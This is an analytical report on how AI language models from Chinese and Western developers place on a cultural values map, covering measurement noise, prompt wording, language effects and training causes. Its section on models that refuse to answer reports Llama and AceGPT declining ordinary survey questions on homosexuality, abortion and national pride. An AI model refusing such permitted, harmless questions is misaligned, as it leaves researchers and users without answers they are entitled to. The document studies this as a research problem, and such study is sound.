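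### Taiwan, Tiananmen and the map items

Chinese and Western models differ most sharply on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese state. The Economist asked several widely used models about a range of controversial subjects. Its chart shows that the models all agreed on same-sex marriage but varied on whether Taiwan is a sovereign and independent country, with which the Chinese model strongly disagreed. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, a Romanian news report, likewise says that Chinese models avoid or limit their answers on Taiwan's independence and the events in Tiananmen Square, but that many of them give progressive answers on civil rights, same-sex marriage and gun control.

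The question on same-sex marriage is close to the homosexuality item on the self-expression axis, but the Taiwan question isn't close to any item on the map. A model could repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, refuse to discuss Tiananmen and still answer questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and trust as a typical Swede would. Developers can restrict particular subjects, as Chinese content rules encourage them to do, without changing how the model answers questions about family or religion.

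Political answers also vary between Chinese models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models, in several languages and with different information about the user. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models' attitudes to world leaders, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. So even on politics, a model's origin only roughly predicts its answers.

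Political tuning could still indirectly affect a model's position on the map, because four of the ten items touch on relations between citizens and the state: national pride, respect for authority, petition signing and the post-materialist index. Ozerov's measure of a "pro-China lean" includes support for government authority, which is the part of that measure most closely related to the map.

A different answer on one of these items could move a model substantially on the map. If a model chose order and stable prices instead of free speech and a say in government, its post-materialist index would fall from 3 to 1, or by 3.21 standard deviations on the figures used in the worked example. With five equally weighted items, the model would move 0.64 units to the left. All the countries in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* lie within 1.59 units of one another on the same scale.

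But even a strong effect of this kind would not put a model where the Chinese public is. A model that put order first and praised authority would move left and down on the map, while China is to the left of the English-speaking countries and above them. A model's loyal answers about the government are therefore a poor predictor of whether it will fall near China on the map.

Chinese models' known positions on the right-hand side of the map rule out a large overall shift to the left, but not a political effect on individual items. For example, an answer of 10 on homosexuality scores +2.00, which more than cancels the −1.25 for choosing order and stable prices. Comparing Chinese and Western models on the four items about citizens and the state, separately from the other six, would show whether political control affects any of the answers that determine a model's position.

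## The view that the positions are too unstable to compare

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that chance and prompt wording produce much of the apparent difference in values between models, so a model's coordinates mean little until someone has measured how much they vary. Both sides of the argument about developer origin instead treat a model's answers as a fixed trait that they can compare with another model's.

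Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already questioned cultural tests of this kind. They tested three assumptions: that cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the test's design, that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, all three assumptions failed for five leading models. The second failure matters for the map because it represents a whole culture with ten questions, so a model could match the Chinese public on those ten and differ from it on other issues.

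### How the noise-to-signal ratio works

Nguyen and Ahmad measured three kinds of variation for each of their twelve models on each map item, using 4,800 different queries in all.

The first is variation across random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random choices a model makes as it writes. The researchers asked each question ten times with the same prompt but different seeds, then calculated the standard deviation of the answers. They set the temperature to 1 for the open-weight models.

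To measure variation across wordings, they used 30 prompts, with ten descriptions of the respondent each written in three tones. The standard tone is the neutral one from Tao and colleagues' study. The friendly prompts add phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine view", and the combative ones add ones like "Be direct and give your candid response". The open-weight models answered the prompts at temperature 0.

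The spread between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to a question. The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) combines the three:

- NSR = (seed variation + wording variation) / spread between models

On the question about homosexuality, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, Yi-6B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.95 across seeds and 1.54 across wordings, and the spread between models was 2.16. Dividing the sum of a model's two deviations by that spread gives (1.95 + 1.54) / 2.16 = 1.62 for Yi-6B and (0.48 + 0.49) / 2.16 = 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. When this ratio is above 1, the model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models, and asking the question once can't reliably distinguish that model from the group average.

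### Which models and questions fail

The researchers could calculate the ratio for 117 model-question pairs. It was above 1 in 49 of them (42 percent) and above 2 in 14. The median was 0.87. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion, because the model's answers swung between the two ends of the scale.

| Model | Developer origin | Median NSR | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
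| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
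| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Chinese and Western models are about equally noisy. The four Chinese models fail on 18 of 40 items (45 percent) and the seven Western ones on 27 of 68 (40 percent). Models from the same company can differ greatly, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may phrase the same answer in ways their software counts as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

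These figures suggest that some of the earlier comparisons are more reliable than others. GPT-4o and Yi-6B are only 0.52 units apart on the map, but both are among the noisiest models in the group, so their closeness could easily be an accident and is weak evidence that origin matters little. The distance of 4.82 units between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B is much more reliable, since those two models fail on only two items between them.

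Abortion is the least reliable item, with a median ratio of 1.38, followed by the post-materialist index (1.18) and national pride (1.05). The autonomy index (0.00) and respect for authority (0.42) are the most reliable. Neither axis is clearly more reliable than the other, with 24 failures in 59 pairs on the self-expression items and 25 in 58 on the secular ones.

A model can have a low ratio even if its answers change with the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of only 0.57 on homosexuality, yet its answers to 25 of the 29 other wordings differed from its answer to the first. It passes because the models differ from one another even more than Claude's own answers do.

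Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any item with a ratio above 1 before drawing conclusions about a model's culture. That removes the noisy answers, but it also leaves different models with different questions. Yi-6B would have only the question on respect for authority, so nobody could place it on the self-expression axis.

### A change of tone and the distance to China

Changing only the tone of the prompts moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units from its position under the standard prompts, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad call the larger shift comparable to the distances between countries, though they don't publish coordinates for any country.

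On Tao and colleagues' map, Finland and Taiwan are between 2.20 and 2.60 units apart, which is a rough guide to the distance between Protestant Europe and China. A change of tone could move a model that whole distance if Nguyen and Ahmad's map had the same scale, but their map probably spreads countries further apart, so a shift of 2.41 units on it would cover less of the distance. That shift is still far larger than the 0.29 units between the Chinese and Western averages on the self-expression axis.

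Compared with the neutral prompts behind the published positions, both the friendly and the combative prompts moved the average model towards self-expression and secular values. The combative prompts raised it by 0.51 units on the secular axis. These results give no reason to think that a different tone would bring Chinese models closer to the Chinese public.

Part of the movement may also be a sensible response to a change in the question. The standard prompt instructs the model to answer as a human being, often an average one. The prompts in other tones keep that instruction but also request an honest or frank opinion, which invites the model to give its own view. People would also answer differently for themselves than for a typical person, and we wouldn't call that difference noise.

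Some gaps are too wide for tone to explain. No model moved by more than 2.41 units, and Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved, so a change of tone would still leave the two larger Qwen models at least 2.30 units apart. Tone could explain a gap of one or two units between a Chinese and an American model, unless both are as steady as Qwen2.5-3B.

### Models that refuse to answer

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position because they declined to answer some of the ten questions. Llama declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, tuned on Arabic text, declined the national pride question in all 30 and gave only four usable answers about the importance of God and nine about abortion.

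Some questions that models refused at temperature 0 got answers in some runs at temperature 1. Llama gave a usable answer on homosexuality in three of ten runs, and AceGPT gave one on national pride in five of ten. A model gives its most likely response at temperature 0, and for these questions that was a refusal. Llama did not answer the question on abortion at either setting.

Developers train chatbots to be cautious on contested subjects, and several of the map items concern those subjects, so models don't skip questions at random. The gaps can therefore bias a comparison as well as make it less precise. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the better this training works, the less useful the model is as a survey respondent.

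Leaving out models that refuse to answer biases a comparison of developers, because it keeps only the models whose developers allowed an answer. In this group, all four Chinese models have a position, while the American average lacks Meta's model. Its answers could have mattered, since a single question can move a model a long way. On the survey figures used in the worked example, changing the answer on homosexuality from 1 to 10 is a difference of 2.80 standard deviations. This moves a model 0.56 units on an equally weighted axis, about a third of the distance between the most and least self-expressive countries on that scale.

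Researchers could instead drop the refused questions for every model, but this would remove some of the items that best separate China from Sweden. The remaining option is to fill in the missing answers. As an experiment, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT a neutral answer on national pride, which put it at about (0.5, 1.5). Its nearest neighbours were East Asian and Eastern European countries, and no Middle Eastern country was nearby. They don't treat this as a real position, since it depends on an answer they supplied.

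Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can backfire too. In an earlier version of the test, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's wording. The God item then had the highest median ratio of the ten items, at 1.45. When they returned to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95.

### How much the noise undermines

The 42 percent figure is somewhat high because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. When two sources of variation are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For Yi-6B on homosexuality, this is √(1.95² + 1.54²) = 2.48, which lowers the ratio from 1.62 to 1.15. Applying the same formula to the rest of their results leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1, or roughly a third. GPT-4o's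 failures drop from six to about three, but Yi-6B still fails on eight.

The ratio also describes single answers, whereas each published position is an average over ten wordings and so varies less. If wording effects were random, averaging ten answers would reduce Yi-6B's wording variation on homosexuality from 1.54 to about 0.49. Seed variation hardly affects the published positions of the open-weight models, because the researchers obtained those at temperature 0. The coordinates are therefore steadier under neutral prompts than the ratios suggest. Averaging doesn't correct for tone, though, because a whole set of friendly prompts can push a model in the same direction.

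Another weakness is that the ratio depends on which models are in the group. Yi-6B's combined variation on homosexuality is 3.49. If the researchers had added enough models that reject homosexuality to raise the spread from 2.16 to 3.5, Yi-6B would have passed with the same answers. In a group of nearly identical models, even slight variation would exceed the spread between them. To find out whether a model resembles the Chinese or the Swedish public, it would make more sense to divide by the difference between those two publics. Nguyen and Ahmad don't report the ratio in that form.

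Claude Sonnet 4.6's place near the top of the table is weak evidence that it is steadier than the other models. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed, so the researchers ran the model at deterministic settings, which made its seed variation zero. Its ratios are 0.93 for the importance of God and 0.97 for the autonomy index. A seed variation of just 0.13 on each would push both ratios above 1 and raise its failures from one item to three.

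Passing the test doesn't show that an answer reflects a value either, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. The ratio measures whether repeated measurements agree (reliability), not whether they measure what they are supposed to (validity). Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answers consistently enough to pass on all ten items but is more secular than any country on the chart. The prompts were also all in English, so the results can't show whether Qwen and Yi would be steadier or have different positions on the map if prompted in Chinese.

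Noise that defeats a comparison of two models can leave a pattern shared by all of them intact. All ten models with a position are to the right of the average country, and random errors would have scattered them to both sides. One possible objection is that random answers might themselves lean to the right, because the middle of a scale isn't always the human average. We can check this with the survey averages from the worked example. A model that chose every answer at random would average the following standardised scores:

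| Item | Average score from random answers |
|---|---|
| Happiness | −0.84 |
| Trust in people | +0.49 |
| Petition signing | +0.25 |
| Homosexuality | +0.60 |
| Post-materialist index | +0.35 |

The mean is +0.17, compared with 0.75 for the most self-expressive country on the same scale, so random answering would produce a slight lean to the right. That might be enough to explain the self-expression score of a model like Gemma2-2B, which is only 0.50 units to the right of the average country on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, but it is unlikely to explain the scores of models three units to the right. The evidence that Chinese and Western models share this lean is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them.

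### Everyday dilemmas instead of survey questions

If the positions came mainly from the questionnaire, other ways of bringing out a model's values should give a different picture. The dilemmas in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, allow one such check. The model has to choose between options A and B, but the researchers don't wait for it to write an answer. They read the scores it gives to the two letters as its next word and convert them to a probability:

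- P = e^(score of the secular or self-expressive option) / (sum of e^score for both options)

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The calculation involves no sampling, so P does not vary across seeds. The researchers randomise which option is labelled A, in case a model favours one letter.

This method also works when the model would refuse to answer, because the two letters always have scores. When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, Llama-3.2-3B refused 10 percent of them after a short instruction to answer as a person from a named country, and 30 percent after a detailed description of such a person. The drawback is that P can describe a choice that no user would ever see the model make.

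The researchers don't compare Qwen-3-4B, the study's one Chinese model, with China. They do report how far each model is from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam when the prompt names no country. These are the distances for the first three:

| Distance from | Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 | 2.14 | 1.71 |
| India | 3.59 | 3.66 | 2.45 |
| Mexico | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.65 |

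Distances from three points fix a position on a flat map, as long as the points aren't in a straight line. Qwen and Google's Gemma must therefore be at almost the same place, with Meta's Llama further away. All three models are closer to Denmark than to India or Mexico, but none is close to Denmark. The questionnaire results agree on the main points: the models lean towards the West without matching a Western country, and the Chinese model is close to an American one.

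The dilemmas also seem less sensitive to the prompt. Telling a model in one line that it was a person from Denmark, India or Mexico changed its distance from that country by no more than 0.23 units. This doesn't prove that the positions stayed the same, because a model can move on the map without changing its distance from a country.

It is less certain how well the dilemmas measure the two axes. Vietnamese respondents' answers to the two versions were significantly correlated on six items, but the correlation for trust was negative (−0.30). If the researchers scored trust in the same direction as the other items, people who said they trusted others chose the trusting option less often. That leaves five items on which the two methods agree, and four of them (God, authority, autonomy and abortion) belong to the secular axis. The fifth, homosexuality, is the only one on the self-expression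 axis, where China and Protestant Europe differ most. The researchers explain that some dilemmas measure something slightly different. The happiness dilemmas, for example, make people choose between happiness and duty.

### Open-ended answers to ordinary requests

People don't usually ask chatbots survey questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 21 models' answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or personal advice. Most of the researchers work at Meta. They released the first version in July 2025, so the models are no longer the newest.

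The researchers wrote 60 requests, 70 percent of which concerned one of the map's two axes. Each came with three prepared answers, one leaning towards each end of an axis and one balanced. Every model answered each request in its own words 20 times at temperature 1, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. An answer scored 1 if it was more secular or more self-expressive, 0 if it leaned the other way and 0.5 for a tie. On the prepared answers, whose lean the researchers already knew, GPT-4o's judgments were correct 80 to 84 percent of the time on the secular axis and 88 to 91 percent on the self-expression axis.

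In English, almost all the scores from all 21 models fell in the secular and self-expressive quadrant, even at a high temperature. This is good evidence that the shared lean doesn't come from asking survey questions. Random mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, would pull the scores towards the middle, so they can't have created the lean, but GPT-4o could have a consistent bias in how it scores the two axes.

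The results on the secular axis are more uniform than those from the questionnaire, on which four of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models scored below the average country. But the two studies use different baselines, so a model can be more secular than a balanced answer about wedding toasts and still give traditional answers about God and national pride.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among the prepared answers and a standard one from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They report that the models' range of scores covers only 41 percent of people's preferences, but that figure excludes every case in which someone chose the Llama answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. People therefore liked the models' usual style more than the 41 percent figure suggests.

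The study is of little use for comparing Chinese and Western models. The models named in its setup description are from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and it provides no known position for Qwen, DeepSeek or any other Chinese family. China wasn't among the five countries either. People's preferences varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries, so we couldn't use even a Chinese model's score on this test to tell whether it was closer to one country's public than to another's.

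## Whether the language of the question matters more than the developer

The main sets of positions on the map, including those Nguyen and Ahmad calculated, come from questions in English. If a Chinese model answers differently in Chinese, comparing developers only in English may hide a real difference between them or make an effect of the language look like an effect of the developer. On the survey questions Haslett and colleagues used, matching the prompt language to a respondent's country improved the fit about five times as much as matching the developer's country.

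On political questions, the gap between a Chinese and a Western model can depend heavily on the language used. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models on the Political Compass, a test with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and the French model Mistral Large were 1.56 units apart in English, 0.76 in French and 0.33 in Spanish, so the gap was nearly five times as large in English as in Spanish. Mistral moved by more than two units between languages, while Qwen hardly moved.

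A comparison of developers made only in English also holds in Chinese if switching languages shifts Chinese and Western models by the same amount. Suppose an American and a Chinese model both score 3 on the self-expression axis in English. If both score 2 in Chinese, there is still no gap between them, so the English result holds. But if the American model scores 2 in Chinese and the Chinese model scores 1, the English test misses a gap of one unit.

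### DeepSeek and GPT models in two languages

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and simplified Chinese, using the same Hofstede questionnaire as in their other study. The prompt described the respondent as an average person, an average person from the United States or an average person from China. They collected 20 full sets of answers for each of the 36 combinations of model, language and description.

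The table gives each model's distance from China's published scores. A total below 90 counts as strong alignment and one between 90 and 120 as soft alignment.

| Model | English, no country | Chinese, no country | English, as a person from China | Chinese, as a person from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 299 | 234 | 177 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245 | 196 | 171 | 222 |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 228 | 161 | 230 |
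| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 89 | 161 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 186 | 115 | 122 |
| GPT-5 | 223 | 213 | 164 | 149 |
| Average | 225 | 191 | 158 | 177 |

The United States and China are between 230 and 245 points apart on this measure, calculated from the models' distances to each country. When asked in English, DeepSeek-V3 was therefore further from China than the United States is.

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions. GPT-5 was much closer to the United States in both languages when the prompt named no country. When it answered as a person from China, it was closer to China than to the United States, but not close enough for even soft alignment. The two models that came closest to China were American. GPT-4.1 reached strong alignment when the researchers simply asked in Chinese, and GPT-4o reached soft alignment when they asked it in English to answer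 as a person from China.

Luther and Brown report that switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15.2 percent. Most of that reduction came from GPT-4.1. Without that model, the reduction is about 5 percent, because GPT-4 moved 100 points farther from China.

Testing only in English would have exaggerated the difference between the two companies. In English, the DeepSeek models were on average 70 points further from China than the OpenAI models, but in Chinese they were 36 points further. Neither difference is evidence that a Chinese developer brings a model closer to the Chinese public. The choice of model mattered more here than the company or the language. OpenAI's four models ranged from 89 to 228 points from China when they answered in Chinese, a wider spread than either difference between the companies.

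Some of the results are hard to interpret as cultural knowledge. Of all 36 combinations, DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as a person from China was closest to the United States, at 63 points away. DeepSeek-V3 also had the same uncertainty avoidance score in all six conditions, so neither the language nor the assigned nationality had any net effect on that dimension.

The distances also depend partly on which models were in the study. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose constants that put the models' scores between 0 and 100. Adding another model with extreme answers could have changed every distance in the table.

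Their other study gives a rough idea of how repeatable the figures are. Five models appear in both studies, and their distances from China, measured in English with no country named, differ by 7 to 17 points between the two. GPT-5's change of 10 points between languages could therefore be chance, but the changes for the other five models are larger.

### Country prompting and Qwen

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared one Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt, English in Kenya and Chinese in China. They tried four kinds of prompt:

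- the question in the local language, with no country named
- the question after a statement that the user comes from the country
- an instruction to answer as if from the country
- a request to predict how someone from the country would answer

The researchers measured how far each answer was from the answers of the matching public. Suppose that 40 percent of people choose the first of four options, 30 percent the second, 20 percent the third and 10 percent the fourth. A model that chooses the first option is on average 1.0 steps away from a respondent, and one that chooses the second is 0.8 steps away. Dividing by the three steps of the scale gives distances of 0.33 and 0.27, so moving from the first option to the second would count as a gain of about 0.07. The lowest possible distance for a single answer in this example is 0.27, because people disagree with one another.

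The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models to the matching public, compared with their answers in English with no country named. A negative figure means they moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
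| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The country prompts ranked in the same order for Qwen as for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Stating the user's country helped least, role-play helped more and prediction helped most. Qwen started closer to the human answers than those two models and gained only about half as much from prediction, though still more than Claude. Its final distance was 0.283, compared with 0.270 for GPT-5.4 and 0.291 for Gemini.

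Qwen stood out more when only the language changed. Its answers changed about as much as those of the American models, but they moved further from the answers of people who speak the language. This average covers 13 settings, only one of which is Chinese, so it doesn't show whether Qwen has the same problem in Chinese. Each model also answered each question only once per prompt and setting, so small differences between models could be chance.

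Asking Qwen to predict the answers of people in Britain, Canada or the United States made it less accurate (−0.020, −0.030 and −0.012). All four models gained little in these countries, and Claude was also especially weak there, so this isn't clearly a Chinese trait. Tao and colleagues similarly found that naming Finland moved GPT-4o away from the Finnish average. Naming a country in the prompt does little to help a model whose default answers already resemble that country's. China, by contrast, was among the countries where prediction helped most across the four models.

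Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages, which allows another check on whether a local developer helps. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the answers of Arabic speakers when it was asked to predict them (−0.022), while all four large models moved closer. Yandex's Russian model gained only 0.010 from prediction in Russian, compared with 0.081 for GPT-5.4, but it did slightly better than GPT-5.4 and Qwen when answering as a person from Russia. The local models were much smaller than the best general models, so their poor results may reflect ability more than origin.

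### Different answers that don't match the local public

The strongest claim that language matters more than the developer comes from a preliminary draft, Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. If this result holds up, a Chinese model and an American model give more similar answers in the same language than either one gives in two different languages.

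Even so, the answers given in Chinese might not resemble those of people in China. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this idea by asking GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions are, using the languages of the original surveys in each country. Its answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Answers in languages from the same family didn't reliably group together.

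*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports a similar result for ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and one from Alibaba. The models answered 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. Changing the language changed their answers, as did telling them to answer as a person from a particular country. But the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Whatever their origin, they gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on subjects such as social tolerance.

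In that study, naming the culture improved the fit more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Luther and Brown's averages show the same pattern. The models came closest to China when they answered in English as a person from China, at 158 points, compared with 177 in Chinese. But Haslett and colleagues found the two effects about equal, so naming a country doesn't consistently work better across studies. None of these studies gives good reason to expect that asking in Chinese will by itself produce the Chinese public's answers.

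### Fifteen questions in six languages

A small experiment in the online magazine The Argument, *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025), found much less variation. Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 15 questions based on the World Values Survey. Some came directly from the survey, and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked each question three times in each language.

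On most questions, the models gave similar answers in every language. They rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, and they told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault. In English, Chinese and Arabic, ChatGPT advised a parent who didn't accept a gay son to listen without judgment. Piper concludes that the chatbots are secular, Western liberals in every language.

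One of the few clear exceptions was a difference between developers that appeared only in Chinese. A user wanted to attend a protest against new labour laws, but their sister thought it was dangerous. DeepSeek helped the user reassure her in both languages, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT was willing to give advice on protesting in both languages.

The effect of DeepSeek's caution on its map position is less clear. The related map item is about signing a petition, and in one Chinese reply DeepSeek suggested lawful petitions as an alternative to a rally. So it might discourage protest and still give the self-expressive answer on that item.

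Another example shows that an apparent cultural difference can have little effect on the map. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT chose good manners, independence and hard work. In English it chose tolerance, independence and perseverance. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, which makes it doubtful that ChatGPT's Chinese answer reflects traditional Chinese values. Good manners, hard work and tolerance don't count towards the autonomy index. If perseverance counts as determination, the English answer scores 2 and the Chinese answer 1, a difference of one point on a single map item.

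Three answers per question are enough to detect a large, consistent difference but not a modest shift in how often a model chooses each option. Piper also saw Claude reasoning in English before it replied in another language. If other models do the same, that could explain why their answers are so alike. It could also explain why some older studies found larger differences, since earlier models usually answered without such reasoning.

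### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count as a difference. Piper looked for significant differences in what the models told a user, whereas Han and Liu compared the full spread of answers. If a model always rates an action 5 out of 10 in English, but in Chinese rates it 1 half the time and 9 the other half, the average is 5 in both languages, and comparing averages would miss the change. A model's position on the map is an average, so it might hardly move even when the language changes the spread of answers.

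The effect of language also depends on the subject of the question. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini condemned tax evasion and bribery almost equally in every language. On personal questions such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers varied less between countries than people's do and stayed near the Western range. On political violence, they varied more than people's do. Language would therefore appear to matter much more in a questionnaire about political violence than in one about cheating.

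Ratings of political figures show most clearly that language and developer both have an effect. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares these ratings across models. The divide between models from different regions was generally similar to that between the regions' main languages. It was even larger between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. Ratings of political figures are also where we would most expect Chinese state media in the training text to have an influence. But the map items cover only some personal subjects and no named politicians.

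Translation alone can produce a language effect. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the World Values Survey's question about casual sex refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. A person or a model with fixed views could reasonably answer the two versions differently. Official translations keep the comparison with each country's survey fair, but they don't guarantee that a question means the same in every language.

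Refusals also vary by language. The models in Piper's test usually declined to answer questions about abortion directly, whatever the language. On less sensitive questions, they refused more often in English and French than in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. Wedgwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemini refused especially often in Arabic when the prompt named a country. A model might therefore have a position in Chinese but not in English, or the reverse, even if its values were the same in both languages.

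### Chinese-language answers on the map

No published study appears to have put the ten map items in Chinese to both Chinese and Western models and plotted their answers. The closest is *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), an early test on the same two axes. It asked GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE how much they agreed with 18 statements on subjects such as God, abortion, obedience and trust, then measured each model's distance from two human reference points, one for Chinese speakers and one for English speakers.

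| Model | Language | Distance from Chinese reference | Distance from English reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | English | Not reported | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| ERNIE | English | Not reported | 0.07 |
| ERNIE | Chinese | 0.24 | 0.11 |

In English, ERNIE was slightly closer to English speakers than GPT-4 was, so a test only in English would have shown no sign of Chinese influence. In Chinese, ERNIE was closer to Chinese speakers than GPT-4 was, and its position shifted by 0.18 units between the two languages, twice as much as GPT-4's.

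The effect was still too small to put ERNIE near the Chinese public. The two reference points are 0.30 to 0.35 units apart, and ERNIE's Chinese answers fall only about a third of the way from the English point to the Chinese one.

These figures don't give ERNIE a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, because Wang and colleagues used a different scale and their 18 statements only partly overlap with the ten map items. Some of the statements are also hard to interpret. One combines a fear that political action could be used against the respondent with a belief that petitions have no effect, so a model might agree with only half of it. Both models date from 2023, and results from one Chinese model can't show whether Qwen or DeepSeek would move the same way.

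## Whether training text, later tuning or state policy sets the position

Chinese and American models could have ended up in the same half of the map for several reasons. They may have learned from much the same text. Chinese developers may have trained their models on answers from American models. Companies in both countries may also have tuned their models to be similarly polite and tolerant. Chinese state policy, by contrast, should pull the two groups apart. The table shows the pattern we would expect from each cause if it were dominant.

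| Cause | Self-expression axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Models that learned from more Chinese text are further left | They are higher if the text reflects the Chinese public, lower if patriotic state media fills it |
| Imitation of Western models | The imitator is close to the model it copied | The imitator is close to the model it copied |
| Post-training | Tuned models are further right than their untuned versions | Depends on how raters treat answers about religion |
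| State policy | Chinese models are further left, mainly because they put order first | Chinese models are lower because they express more national pride and respect for authority |

Most of the experiments measure something related to the map items, such as favour towards a government, rather than the items themselves. They are therefore better evidence that a cause can change a model's answers than of how far it moves the model on the map.

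### Chinese and English in the training text

In pre-training, a model is trained to predict the next word across trillions of words, and it picks up attitudes from that text. If the text about religion and family used to train Chinese models came mainly from English web pages, the models could lean towards the West without anyone intending it. This could be checked by comparing the share of Chinese in each model's training text with the model's position on the map.

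The published figures don't show how much of the training text for DeepSeek's latest model family is Chinese and how much is English. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes more than 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material. DeepSeek collected more multilingual text than it did for V3, to capture less common knowledge from different cultures.

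Even an exact breakdown of the training text by language would be only a rough guide to how each language influences a model's values. Mathematics and code are core parts of DeepSeek-V4's training text and contain little about God or abortion. If a training set were half code and mathematics, 30 percent Chinese prose and 20 percent English prose, Chinese would make up 30 percent of the whole but 60 percent of the text that could teach the model values. DeepSeek also gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, and researchers in many countries, including China, publish much of their work in English.

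Talkie, whose developers used only text from before 1931, is more direct evidence that training text matters. It answered that God is extremely important and that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", according to excerpts from The Economist in Why Evolution Is True. Its answers also gave more weight to law and order than those of any frontier model in the magazine's test. Such answers place a model lower and further left on the map, which fits Talkie's position outside the self-expressive half.

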